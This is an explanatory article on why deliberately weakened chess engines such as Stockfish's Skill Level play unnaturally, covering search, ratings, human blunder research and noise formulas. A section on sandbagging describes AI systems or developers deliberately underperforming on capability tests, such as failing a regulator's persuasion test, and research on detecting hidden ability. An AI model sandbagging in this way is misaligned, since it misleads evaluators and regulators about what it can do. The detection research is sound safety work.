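# Why strong game engines play unnaturally when weakened on purpose, and what this says about AI systems that hide their abilities

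## Strong engines, weak opponents and the complaint about them

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess or Go. The best engines are far stronger than any human, so websites and apps where people play against the computer weaken the engine on purpose, by adding errors to its play or limiting how far it looks ahead. The weakened engine loses to ordinary players, but to many of them it does not feel like a naturally weak opponent. The reasons also matter to people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities. They worry about sandbagging, in which a system deliberately scores below its ability, and a weakened engine is a familiar example of a strong program that plays badly by design.

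Players describe the problem in much the same way. In a forum thread on the chess site Lichess, *Why is stockfish level 1 so difficult & inconsistent to beat?*, a beginner reports that the lowest level of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, occasionally gives away material and loses quickly, but that most games take 60 or more careful moves just to avoid losing. One player in the thread likens a game at this level to concentrating hard for ten moves until the computer gives away a piece for no reason, then for ten more until it gives away another. Buster_Blunder, in *AI silliness*, a post on Chess.com, describes a computer opponent with a nominal rating of 1200 that moves its king for no reason, giving up the chance to castle to safety, but does not blunder once later in the game. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, recalls training against engines turned down to amateur level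 that would give up a bishop for a pawn after a few moves, with nothing else in return, and then play like a grandmaster to the end.

These anecdotes concern different programs and come from people annoyed enough to write them down. Those people disagree on whether weakened engines are too strong or too weak. The Lichess beginner can hardly beat the lowest level, whereas De Billoëz (2021), in *Stockfish 13 crushed and other 1500 elo engines*, set Stockfish to 1500 and watched a home-made engine rated about 1200 beat it easily. They agree, however, that weakened engines mix good moves with senseless ones. In De Billoëz's thread, another engine author, Thomas Jahn, compares the Chess.com bots to a strong computer with a 10% chance of making a random move. A participant in the experiment behind *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) volunteered that Stockfish at a suitable level makes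 bizarre and unrealistic moves. Programmers concede the point too. In the forum thread *How to dumb down/weaken/humanize an engine algorithmically?*, one of them gives reasonably strong play with obvious blunders mixed in as the example of how not to weaken an engine.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine looks ahead and scores positions. Traditionally, a score of +1 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Modern engines' scores depend on much more than material, so the Stockfish developers have tied the scale to results. A score of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances and an almost certain draw. They fitted these percentages to games that Stockfish played against itself, so the figures apply to games between two equally strong engines, not to games between beginners.

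The engine looks ahead using minimax search. It tries each of its own moves, then each reply, then each answer to the reply. It scores the positions at the end of these lines and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Suppose a knight can capture a pawn. Looking one turn ahead, the engine scores the capture at +1, a gain of one pawn. Looking two turns ahead, it finds that the opponent can recapture the knight, which is worth about three pawns, and the score falls to −2.

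Engines measure search depth in single turns, so a forced checkmate in five moves needs a depth of 9, because the winner makes five moves and the opponent makes four. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and most later positions offer more. A search that tried them all would become too slow at a depth of 8 or 10, even at millions of positions per second. Engines search deeper by pruning, which means dropping unpromising lines early. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered on average only about 1.5 moves per turn. Multiplying 1.5 by itself 50 times gives about 640 million positions, which a home computer can search. With 20 moves per turn, the number of positions would have 66 digits.

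Even after pruning, the search bears little resemblance to human thinking. AI Factory's *Playing Badly Well*, an article by a game software developer, notes that a conventional chess program paused in mid-search will almost always be examining a junk line. The program finds a good move by searching through an enormous number of silly ones, so there is no reason to expect that weakening it by spoiling this process will produce humanlike mistakes.

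AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, and the open-source Leela Chess Zero work differently. They use a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move in a position a probability of being chosen. The network also estimates the win rate, the engine's chance of winning from that position. Monte Carlo tree search then explores in small steps called visits. Each visit follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. At the end of the line, the search evaluates one new position and adds the result to the running average of every move that led there. Promising moves get more visits, and the engine normally plays the most visited one.

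In an invented case, the policy network gives three legal moves 60%, 30% and 10%. The 60% move turns out to lose a piece a few turns later. After 800 visits, the split might be 180, 600 and 20, and the engine plays the most-visited move, which began at 30%. But the network's raw preferences are already good. Klein points out that DeepMind's Go networks were very strong without search, and that adding tree search made them superhuman.

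### Ratings, and the distance between engines and people

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that predicts results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player at 1600 who meets one at 1400 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 76%. Over 100 games that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The formula takes no account of how the points came about.

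It also uses only the difference between two ratings, so ratings can be compared only among players who have played one another or shared opponents. This may be the whole explanation for De Billoëz's puzzle. Ratings on engine lists come from games between engines, and one reply in the thread quoted a rule of thumb for converting them to the human scale by multiplying by 0.7 and adding 840. By that rule, an engine rated 1200 would be worth 1680 among humans, so its wins against a Stockfish set to play at a human 1500 would be unsurprising. The rule is a hobbyist's estimate, and another expert in the thread preferred to add about 300 points at that level.

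Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to place their engine among humans on a rating scale, since a person would first have to win or draw at least a handful of games against it. Magnus Carlsen led the international chess federation's list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, a rating list for engines, put Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February, and Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19. The two lists use different scales. If they shared one, the 808-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish 18 would mean an expected score for Carlsen of less than one point in a hundred games.

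Games with a material handicap give a better sense of the gap between engines and humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela beats grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games while playing without one of its rooks. In blitz, where players have less time, a human needs nearly the strength of an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, to score evenly against Leela without its queen.

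### Three goals for a weakened engine

A player who asks for a weaker opponent may want an engine that loses often enough, one that plays at a steady level, or one that plays the moves a weaker player would play.

Whether a weakened engine loses often enough depends only on results, so an Elo rating measures it directly. But the number in an engine's menu is a rough guide. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) ran matches between three strength settings of Stockfish. The higher settings beat the lower ones, but the results did not fit a consistent Elo scale. Flick and colleagues treat the settings as labels and warn against reading them as human ratings.

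A program can have a correct rating and still play very unevenly. If it plays half its games at the level of 800 and half at 1600, it scores 9% against a 1200 player in its bad games and 91% in its good ones. That averages 50%, the same as a steady 1200 would score. The level can also vary within one game. Buster_Blunder guessed that the bot played at 300 now and then and at 2000 the rest of the time.

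Playing as a weaker player would is harder to define formally. Roughly, a natural move is one that players of the relevant level would accept as an honest attempt. Jahn gives an example from a game between two people rated a little above 1000. White's queen had captured a rook, and both players were absorbed in a series of exchanges around a white knight. When Jahn took the knight, White immediately recaptured with a bishop that had been guarding a rook on the back rank. Jahn's queen then took that rook, giving checkmate. The mistake was enormous, but it had an understandable reason, and Jahn had anticipated and hoped for it. The bots' blunders, by contrast, always came without warning or apparent reason.

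The closest thing to a measure of how humanlike a program's play is is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program picks the move a human actually played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explicitly distinguishes this from playing strength. Engines that look only a few turns ahead can match the overall strength of human players at various levels, but whether they also choose the same moves has to be tested separately.

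Klein's example shows how an engine can lose as often as its operator wants and still play moves that no person would. A common way to weaken an engine is to give it a handicap in pawns. The program subtracts the handicap from the score of the best move and plays a move whose score is close to the result. The operator can adjust the handicap until the opponent wins half the games. In the example, a pawn is attacking White's bishop, and any chess player, however weak, would move the bishop. The engine Fruit scores the retreat at 0.0 and the next best move, a pawn advance that abandons the bishop, at about −1.5. With a handicap of two pawns, the advance is an acceptable choice, and a safeguard against gross blunders does not rule it out, because the loss is smaller than the handicap.

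An engine and a human with the same rating can still play differently. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine at 1500, playing against itself, with Lichess players rated between 1500 and 1520. From equally favourable positions, the engine scored more than the humans did. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two rating scales, but its direction fits the complaint that weakened engines throw pieces away and then make no further mistakes.

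The goals can also conflict. A contributor to the programmers' thread asks for an engine that is inconsistent in the ways that weak humans are, and an engine that played at a perfectly even level would not meet that request.

### Sandbagging and the weakened engine

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. "Strategic" means that the AI system or its developer keeps the score down because it expects to benefit. For example, a developer might train a model to fail a regulator's test of persuasive ability to get permission to release it. A model that gives wrong answers because its training data happened to contain weaker models' answers is not sandbagging, since nobody planned it. "Underperformance" means that the system shows much less ability than it has. In practice, its actual ability is the best result anyone can get with current elicitation, the techniques for bringing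 out what a model can do, such as better prompts or further training. "Evaluation" covers only tests of what a system can do, which excludes slack work in everyday use and feigned good behaviour on tests of what a system would choose to do.

A weakened engine in a chess app underperforms on purpose, but it is not sandbagging, because the operator announces the limit and nobody relies on the engine's losses as evidence of what it can do. A tester who sees a low score from a language model cannot tell from the score alone whether the ability is missing or held back. With an engine, anyone can switch the limit off and measure the difference. Stockfish plays at about 1320 on its lowest skill level, according to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), and at 3200 or more on its highest. Because the engine's full strength is known, researchers can use it to check whether a proposed sign of hidden strength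 appears in the weakened engine but not in a program that is weak even without a limit.

Chess also has practical advantages, which may be why a thought experiment about detecting sandbagging features a chess program that could play at 3000 but limits itself to 1500. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note that skill and the relevant knowledge are both hard to measure in ordinary language, but in chess ratings quantify skill, engines grade every move, and a program can determine from the board whether, for example, a piece is under threat. They studied Maia-2, a neural network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, in positions where it blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. At settings below 1200, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation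 of the position into a move, raised this to 82.8%, so most of what the network needed for the better move was already present when it played the worse one.

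## How genuinely weak players make mistakes

Calling a weakened engine's mistakes unnatural means comparing them with human mistakes. Weak players blunder more often in some positions than in others, and more often when they are short of time. They also blunder more often than stronger players in almost every position. Researchers have measured these effects in millions of moves, mostly from online games.

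### Difficulty and skill

To count mistakes, a researcher has to know the right move, and an engine's score is only an estimate. Two moves with different scores may lead to the same result. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoids this problem by using only positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from positions where the game is over. The solutions, called tablebases, list the result of every position if both sides play perfectly. In this study, a blunder is a move that makes that result worse for the player, for example by turning a win into a draw.

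The positions came from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. The analysis excluded positions that were already lost, since a player can't blunder in them. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

The study's measure of difficulty, the blunder potential, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 30 legal moves and 24 of them throw away the win, the blunder potential is 0.8, and someone moving at random would blunder 80% of the time. People do much better than that, but their blunder rate climbs steeply as the share grows. A simple formula roughly describes the climb:

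$$\text{blunder rate} \approx \frac{\beta}{k-(k-1)\beta}$$

Here β is the blunder potential, and k is how many times more likely the player is to pick any one sound move than any one blunder. The best-fitting k is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. For an amateur, the formula gives a blunder rate of 0.7% at β = 0.1, 6% at 0.5 and 38% at 0.9. For a tournament player, the rates are 0.1%, 1% and 8%.

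Blunder rates varied more with the difficulty of the position than with the player's rating. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, the weakest blundered less often than the strongest did in positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher, even though the Elo formula gives a player with a 600-point lead an expected score of 97%. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. A higher rating reduced the blunder rate by about the same proportion at every level of difficulty, so a weaker player's additional blunders fall mainly in hard positions.

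Anderson and colleagues also tested how well each factor predicts a blunder. They built a set of amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program given only the difficulty of the position was right 75% of the time, and blunder potential alone was enough for 73%. The two players' ratings gave 55% and the time left gave 53%, and neither improved the prediction when added to difficulty. Rating was a better predictor when the position stayed the same, reaching 62% on its own in 25 positions that had each produced over 500 blunders. So skill does matter, but it is hard to judge from one move. The 97% expected score comes from small differences that add up over a whole game.

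Stronger players usually blunder less, but not in every position. Some six-piece positions occurred thousands of times, often enough to compare players of different ratings on the same board. In several of these positions the blunder rate hardly changed with rating, and in several others stronger players blundered more. In the examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so stronger players had nothing to gain later by deliberately giving up the win. An imitation of a weak player that plays worse in every position would therefore get these positions wrong.

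### Time

The amateurs in this study had three minutes each for the whole game. Their blunder rate stayed nearly flat until about the last ten seconds, then rose sharply, which may be why the time left predicts so little across all moves. Extra time helped strong players proportionally more than weak ones.

Players who thought longer about a move blundered more, even in the same position, probably because people think longest when they do not know what to do. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found the same association in professional games.

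Players short of time may also be facing harder positions, so a higher blunder rate does not by itself show that time pressure causes the mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tried to separate the effect of the clock from that of the position. In their sample of Lichess games, players with more than half their starting time left made moves that were on average 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the engine's best. With less than 5% left, their moves were 136 centipawns worse. Dziwniel and Lu trained a neural network to predict human moves from the board, the ratings and the clocks, and then gave it false clock readings.

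Human players with under 5% of their time left blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, a network trained on human games blundered on 11.4% of moves when given the true clock readings, and on 9.0% when given readings typical of a player with plenty of time. By that comparison, the low clock readings caused about a fifth of the network's blunders in time trouble. This result applies to people only as far as the network resembles them.

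A second network, trained without clock information, made moves that were slightly too weak when there was plenty of time and about 15 centipawns too strong in time trouble. An opponent that ignores the clock therefore plays less like a person in time trouble, when people play worst.

### A formula for fallible choice

Blunder potential treats all wrong moves alike and needs a solved position. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, built a model that works in any position an engine can score. It gives every legal move a probability that depends on how much worse the move is than the best one. Let $\delta_i$ be that gap for move $i$, in pawns, after a logarithm has shrunk the larger gaps. (Once a player is losing badly, one more pawn matters less.) The model then computes

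$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move and $p_i$ that of move $i$. The best move has $y = 1$. As a move gets worse, its $y$ shrinks towards zero and its probability falls quickly.

Two numbers describe the player. The sensitivity, $s$, controls how well the player tells the best move from slightly inferior ones, and lower values are better. The consistency, $c$, controls how reliably the player avoids clearly poor moves, and higher values are better. Regan and Haworth fitted both to tournament games from 2006 to 2009, with one pair of values for each hundred points of rating. They found $s$ = 0.080 and $c$ = 0.513 at 2700, and $s$ = 0.168 and $c$ = 0.436 at 1600. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's top choice 56% of the time, and those rated 1600 chose it 43% of the time.

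Suppose a player in an even position has three legal moves. One keeps the balance, one loses half a pawn and one loses three pawns. With the fitted values, a 2700 player picks the best move 83% of the time, the small mistake 17% and the large mistake practically 0%. For a 1600 player, the figures are 73%, 25% and 2%. The weaker player still usually finds the best move, but is somewhat more likely to make the small mistake and far more likely to make the large one.

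*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) uses a simpler model with a single number, how much better one move must be than another for a player to notice. It assumes 100 centipawns (one pawn) for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. With these values in a standard logistic curve, a beginner choosing between two moves would pick one that is a full pawn better 73% of the time, and an expert would pick it almost always.

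This family of models is compatible with the endgame study because the models predict how often players find the best move, while the study looks at how often they blunder. In the models, a best move that is far better than the rest is easy to find, yet a position with only one sound move has the highest blunder potential. If five moves are equally good, a player will pick the engine's favourite only about 20% of the time, but loses nothing by playing one of the other four. When only one move is good, more players find it, but everyone who misses it blunders.

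A more serious problem is that the model uses only the engine's final scores, so it gives the same probability to a move that loses a knight immediately and one that loses it four turns later. A beginner is far more likely to play the second. Regan and Haworth propose including scores from shallower searches as well, and they expect stronger players to give more weight to the deeper ones.

They also treat each move as an independent choice, although people follow plans. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) found that a network predicted human moves 5.24 percentage points more accurately when given the last 20 moves as well as the current position.

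Regan and Haworth suggested that their model could provide more realistic computer opponents, but it has become better known for detecting cheating. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) reports that the international chess federation uses Regan's system for this purpose. The system compares how often a player chose the engine's first choice of move with how often a player of that strength would be expected to.

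### Predicting blunders in ordinary positions

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* extended blunder prediction beyond solved endgames. It converts Stockfish's scores into chances of winning, based on how human games ended from positions with the same scores, and defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers trained several programs to predict whether the next move in a Lichess game would be a blunder. They tested them on 18 million moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

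| Program | Board only | Board, ratings, time left and engine score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Deeper network modelled on AlphaZero | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest learned from only 3 million moves and the networks from about 450 million, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the methods. The best network was correct about two-thirds of the time when given only the board position. Adding information such as the engine score, the ratings and the clock raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the engine score rather than the ratings or the clock. The clock also has a smaller effect here than in ordinary play, because the data excluded the fastest games and every move made with under 30 seconds left.

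A second experiment used positions that had occurred more than ten times. A network had to predict whether over 10% of the players who faced each position had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time. Individual blunders are partly luck, and pooling many players averages some of it out, so the group's blunder rate more closely reflects the difficulty of the position itself. However, positions recur mostly near the beginning and end of a game, so the experiment provides little evidence about the middle.

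### Telling two players apart by where they blunder

If genuinely weak players blunder mainly in hard positions, an observer can in principle distinguish them from a weakened engine that blunders equally often. Suppose both blunder once in 20 moves on average, and 16 of the 20 positions are easy and 4 are hard. The genuinely weak player blunders 1% of the time in easy positions and 21% of the time in hard ones, which gives 0.16 + 0.84 = 1 blunder in 20 moves. The engine blunders 5% of the time in both. Dividing one player's chance of an event by the other's shows how strongly that event suggests one player rather than the other.

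| Event | Genuine player | Weakened engine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder in an easy position | 1% | 5% | 5 to 1 for the engine |
| No blunder in an easy position | 99% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 for the genuine player |
| Blunder in a hard position | 21% | 5% | 4.2 to 1 for the genuine player |
| No blunder in a hard position | 79% | 95% | 1.2 to 1 for the engine |

The observer multiplies these factors, move by move. If twenty moves include one blunder, the product favors the engine by 5.6 to 1 when the position was easy and the genuine player by 4.7 to 1 when it was hard. With no blunder, it favors the engine by only 1.08 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

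If the player is the engine, the evidence for this grows by a factor of about 2.9 every 20 moves. This is a geometric mean, the appropriate average for factors that multiply. If the player is genuine, the evidence for that grows by a factor of about 2.8 over the same number of moves.

Starting from even odds, the observer needs about 86 moves, or two to three games, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the engine. Turk and Polson use the same kind of estimate for catching cheats. In one of their simulations, it predicted detection after 14.7 games, and the median detection time was 14 games. A single senseless blunder is much weaker evidence, because the genuine player in the example makes at least one blunder in an easy position in 15% of 20-move stretches.

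The calculation takes the two genuine rates as known, but they depend on the player's rating and the time left, so an observer who ignored the clock could mistake a person short of time for an engine. The calculation also treats moves as independent, although a person shaken by one blunder may soon make another.

The assumption that the engine blunders at a flat 5% matters even more. An engine that sometimes plays a random legal move blunders more often in positions with a higher blunder potential, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. The genuine player's blunder rates of 1% and 21% happen to lie on Anderson and colleagues' curve for amateurs, at blunder potentials of about 0.13 and 0.80. Suppose the engine plays perfectly except for a random move 19% of the time. It still blunders once in 20 moves, but at rates of 2.5% in the easy positions and 15% in the hard ones. The evidence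 then grows by a factor of only 1.2 per 20 moves, so reaching 100 to 1 takes about 540 moves. An observer could do better by estimating how likely a person would be to play the particular move chosen, as Regan and Haworth's formula does.

### Measuring difficulty for people

The test's main assumption is that the observer can tell which positions a genuine player would find easy and which hard. If the observer's labels were unrelated to real difficulty, both players would blunder 5% of the time under each label, and the observer could not tell them apart however long the game went on.

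An engine's score doesn't fully predict how people will do from a position. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scores as almost exactly equal. Human results still favored one side, typically by about 2 percentage points, after Park adjusted for the players' ratings. The lean was small but real. When Park divided the player accounts into two groups, the lean in one largely predicted the lean in the other. Some of it may come from the players rather than the positions, since people who choose an opening may know it unusually well.

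Thinking time is easy to record, but it partly reflects how close the best moves are in value. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that players rated 2000 or more thought longest in blitz games when the gap between the leading moves was only about 10 centipawns. In such positions the choice is hard, but a wrong choice barely weakens the player's position.

Difficulty also depends on who is playing. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired two networks of similar strength, one trained on human games and the other only on games against itself. Alone, the networks scored 40% and 35% of the points against a weak setting of Stockfish. Together they scored 80%, using a selector that played out both networks' suggestions against that same opponent and chose the one that turned out better. Each network must therefore often have suggested a good move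 where the other went wrong.

Shoresh and Loewenstein also cite a list of moves that people tend to overlook, including retreats, moves at the edge of the board, and quiet moves when a capture or check is available. Blunder potential doesn't reflect these tendencies, because it only counts moves. However, a program can identify the cause of some human errors. Jiao and colleagues studied Maia-2's blunders and found that in 93.6% of the positions, the move chosen at the weakest setting failed to deal with some definable feature of the position, such as a threat to a piece, that the move chosen at the stronger settings dealt with.

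The most direct measure of a position's difficulty is how often people get it wrong. Lichess rates its puzzles this way. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains that each puzzle counts as an opponent that wins when someone fails to solve it, so its rating rises with every failure. But people solving a puzzle know that there is something to find, which nobody tells players during a game. For positions from real games, an observer would therefore need the blunder rates of other players at the same level and with similar time left. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the observer has to rely on a prediction, such as one from the 67.7% network, which makes each blunder weaker evidence.

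## Adding randomness to the choice of move

Most weakened engines choose moves partly at random. Some occasionally play a random legal move. Others add random amounts to the moves' scores before comparing them, or pick a move at random with better moves more likely to be picked. A temperature setting controls how strongly this last method favors better moves.

### Occasional random moves

In the 2016 forum thread *Strategies for weaker play levels*, Evert describes a program that plays only random legal moves. Evert found that its play does not look like chess, so programmers who use random moves mix them with good ones.

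Suppose an engine plays a random legal move 10% of the time and its best move otherwise. In a 40-move game, it plays an average of four random moves and 36 at full strength. Only 1.5% of such games contain no random moves. If a third of the legal moves in a typical position lose a piece, the engine loses an average of 1.3 pieces per game through its random moves.

Chessprogramming Wiki's *Playing Strength* reports an observation by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves, and less on the best or average ones. A few random moves should therefore weaken even Stockfish considerably. But the engine also recovers ground between them. Leela beats grandmasters in rapid games after starting without a rook, so losing one piece would not give an amateur an even game against a top engine. To lose as often as an amateur does,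 the engine has to give away more than an amateur would, so its opponent sees large blunders separated by very strong play. In *How to dumb down/weaken/humanize an engine algorithmically?*, the developer of the engine Crafty rejected randomly chosen moves because they did not feel right.

In Evert's thread, a programmer called Ferdy suggests a more careful version, in which the engine ranks its five best moves by score and plays each rank with a fixed probability. Weak levels pick lower ranks more often. Rank alone is a poor guide, because the second-best move may be almost as good as the best or may lose the queen. Ferdy therefore adds an error margin for each level. If the top four moves score +15, +2, −10 and −200 centipawns, a strong level may play the third but only a weak level may play the fourth.

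### Noise in the scores

Adding noise to the scores makes small errors more likely than large ones, because a small random amount can reverse a small gap between two moves' scores but not a large one. A programmer can add the noise to every position the search evaluates or only to the final scores of the moves available in the current position.

An engine that replaces its evaluation with a random number can still play recognisable chess if it searches ahead, an effect named after the researcher Don Beal. The search favours moves that restrict the opponent and keep the engine's own pieces mobile, and both are sensible aims in chess. Suppose each final position gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the engine looks two turns ahead. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest of $n$ random scores is $1/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.03 if the opponent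 has 30 replies and 0.17 if the opponent has five. The engine therefore tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few replies. If it looks three turns ahead, it also favours positions where it has many moves of its own, because the highest of many random scores is usually high.

Programmers disagree about how strong an engine with a purely random evaluation is. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Crafty's author reports that Crafty 23.2 still played at about 1800 with one, when the aim was 800 or less. Daniel Shawul replied that a test of the idea produced terrible play, well below 1000. Evert published a game in which a program with random evaluation searched eight turns ahead but still put its queen where a knight could take it on move four. It lost to a program that did not search at all and preferred captures, checks and moves towards the centre. The effect probably depends on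 search depth, and Evert thought it made the method scale badly with depth.

Madsen, in *Score Inaccuracy*, a thread about weakening the engine MadChess, avoids the problem by adding errors only to the moves available in the current position. Ed Schröder's engine does the same in its "Club Player" setting, where each move gets a random bonus between 0 and 2 pawns. For two moves whose true scores differ by $g$ pawns, the worse one wins the comparison with probability

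$$\frac{(2-g)^2}{8} \quad \text{for } g \le 2$$

and never wins if the gap is larger. The probability is 28% for a gap of half a pawn, 12.5% for a full pawn and 3% for a pawn and a half.

Real positions offer many more than two moves, and every bad move has its own chance of getting a large random bonus. If one move is a pawn and a half better than each of 29 others, the engine plays one of the 29 about 22% of the time, although each alone would beat the best move only 3% of the time. Like human players, this engine errs more often when most of its moves are bad, but it is as likely to play a pointless move as a plausible one with the same score, which human players are not.

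Schröder reports that the engine keeps its usual style but blunders two or three times a game, "just like the average chess player". Crafty's author objected that such an engine plays several moves like a grandmaster and then one like a novice, which humans do not do. Uri Blass, a player rated near 2000, partly disagreed. He believed that most of a club player's moves are already of grandmaster quality, and that the rating reflects the remaining minority. But he added that a computer usually could not spot those mistakes by looking a single turn ahead. Schröder's engine may therefore make a realistic proportion of bad moves, even if they are not the kind a club player would make.

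### Stockfish's Skill Level

Stockfish combines score noise with a second device that shrinks the gaps between moves. Its Skill Level runs from 0 to 20, where 20 means full strength. At lower levels it scores at least four candidate moves, provided that the position has that many. In Stockfish's source code, each candidate $i$ then receives the total

$$T_i = s_i + \frac{w\,(s_1 - s_i) + d\,r_i}{128}, \qquad w = 120 - 2L$$

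Here $s_i$ is the candidate's score, $s_1$ is the best score, $L$ is the level, and $w$ is the variable named "weakness" in the code. The range $d$ is the gap between the best and worst candidates' scores, capped at the engine's internal value for a pawn. For each candidate, the engine draws a random whole number $r_i$ from 0 to $w-1$. It plays the move with the highest total. In a code comment, the developers credit the idea to Heinz van Saanen and call the expression "our magic formula".

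The term with $s_1 - s_i$ gives every inferior move a bonus proportional to the gap between its score and the best move's. At level 0 the weakness is 120, so the bonus is 120/128 of the gap, which leaves only a sixteenth of it before the engine adds any noise. A move that loses a queen, worth nine pawns, ends up just 0.56 pawns behind the best move. The noise can be worth up to 0.93 pawns, which is enough to put the losing move ahead.

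Take a position with four candidates, where the alternatives to the best move are one, three and nine pawns worse. The formula gives approximately these probabilities:

| Candidate | Level 0 | Level 10 | Level 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 45% | 74% | 90% |
| 1 pawn worse | 35% | 26% | 10% |
| 3 pawns worse | 19% | under 1% | 0% |
| 9 pawns worse | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The table holds the scores fixed to isolate the effect of the noise. The scores also change with the level, because the engine chooses its move as soon as the search reaches a depth of $1+L$, as Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. It keeps that choice even if the search continues. At level 0 it uses the scores from depth 1, extended only to resolve captures and similar immediate tactics. Low levels are therefore weaker because the engine looks less far ahead, as well as because of the noise. Scoring four moves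 instead of one probably does not weaken it further. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, the engine gained about 60 Elo points by doing so at a fixed depth of 18.

The limit of four candidates helps to explain why players find the low levels both too strong and senseless. In a quiet position with four or more good moves, all the candidates are good, so even level 0 plays a sound move. The engine can blunder only when it has fewer than four good moves, and many of those positions are easy for people. If an opponent captures a knight and only one move recaptures it, the other three candidates are each about three pawns worse. Under the formula, level 0 fails to recapture about half the time, while a beginner who can barely follow the engine's quiet moves would recapture at once.

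The rule has changed little over the years. The latest correction, *Fix crash with UCI_LimitStrength and tablebases at the root* (Macůrek, 2026), concerns endgames. With tablebases switched on, Stockfish sorts its candidates by their known results instead of their scores, so the first candidate did not always have the highest score. As a result, the calculated range could be negative, and the engine sometimes crashed or returned an illegal move. Since July 2026 the code has computed the range directly from the candidates' scores. The fault never affected play at full strength, because this code runs only when the engine's strength is limited.

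### From a rating to a level

Most users would rather choose a rating than a level, so Stockfish offers a second setting, UCI_Elo. UCI is the protocol that apps use to communicate with engines. UCI_Elo accepts ratings from 1320 to 3190 in recent versions and takes effect only when a switch called UCI_LimitStrength is on. It then overrides Skill Level. Stockfish's 2026 code converts the rating into a level, fractions included, with a fitted curve:

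$$e = \frac{\text{rating} - 1320}{1870}, \qquad L = 37.2473e^3 - 40.8525e^2 + 22.2943e - 0.3114$$

The code limits the result to between 0 and 19. UCI_Elo is therefore another way of setting the same noise and the same depth.

| UCI_Elo | Skill Level | Depth at which it chooses | Share of each gap cancelled | Largest gap the noise can overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1320 | 0 | 1 | 94% | 14.9 pawns |
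| 1500 | 1.5 | 2 | 91% | 10.6 pawns |
| 2000 | 4.2 | 5 | 87% | 6.7 pawns |
| 2500 | 6.8 | 7 | 83% | 4.8 pawns |
| 3000 | 13.8 | 14 | 72% | 2.6 pawns |
| 3190 | 18.4 | 19 | 65% | 1.8 pawns |

At a nominal rating of 2500, the engine can look seven turns ahead, find that a move loses almost a rook's worth of material, and play it anyway. Human players of that strength lose rooks because they overlook something. The engine rarely makes errors this large, because the bad move must get a very high random number and the other candidate moves very low ones.

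A fitted curve can still make an engine's overall results match the rating it is set to. *UCI_Elo implementation* (VandeVondele, 2019) introduced the setting and tested 17 values between 1375 and 2837 in a tournament. Every measured rating was within 45 points of the number set. VandeVondele wrote that they all agreed within the margins of error, although two, at 2471 and 2562, missed by slightly more. The scale was consistent within that tournament, but VandeVondele acknowledged that its link to other ratings was weaker. Two outside engines that should have been 300 points apart were only 200 apart in these games.

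Stockfish's developers have since refitted the curve using games against versions of another engine, Stash. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the current calibration applies to games with two minutes per player plus one second per move. It is anchored to the CCRL, a rating list for engines, so the number is not a human rating. According to a reply in *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*, a discussion of an earlier version, the minimum is simply the rating the engine reaches at Skill Level 0.

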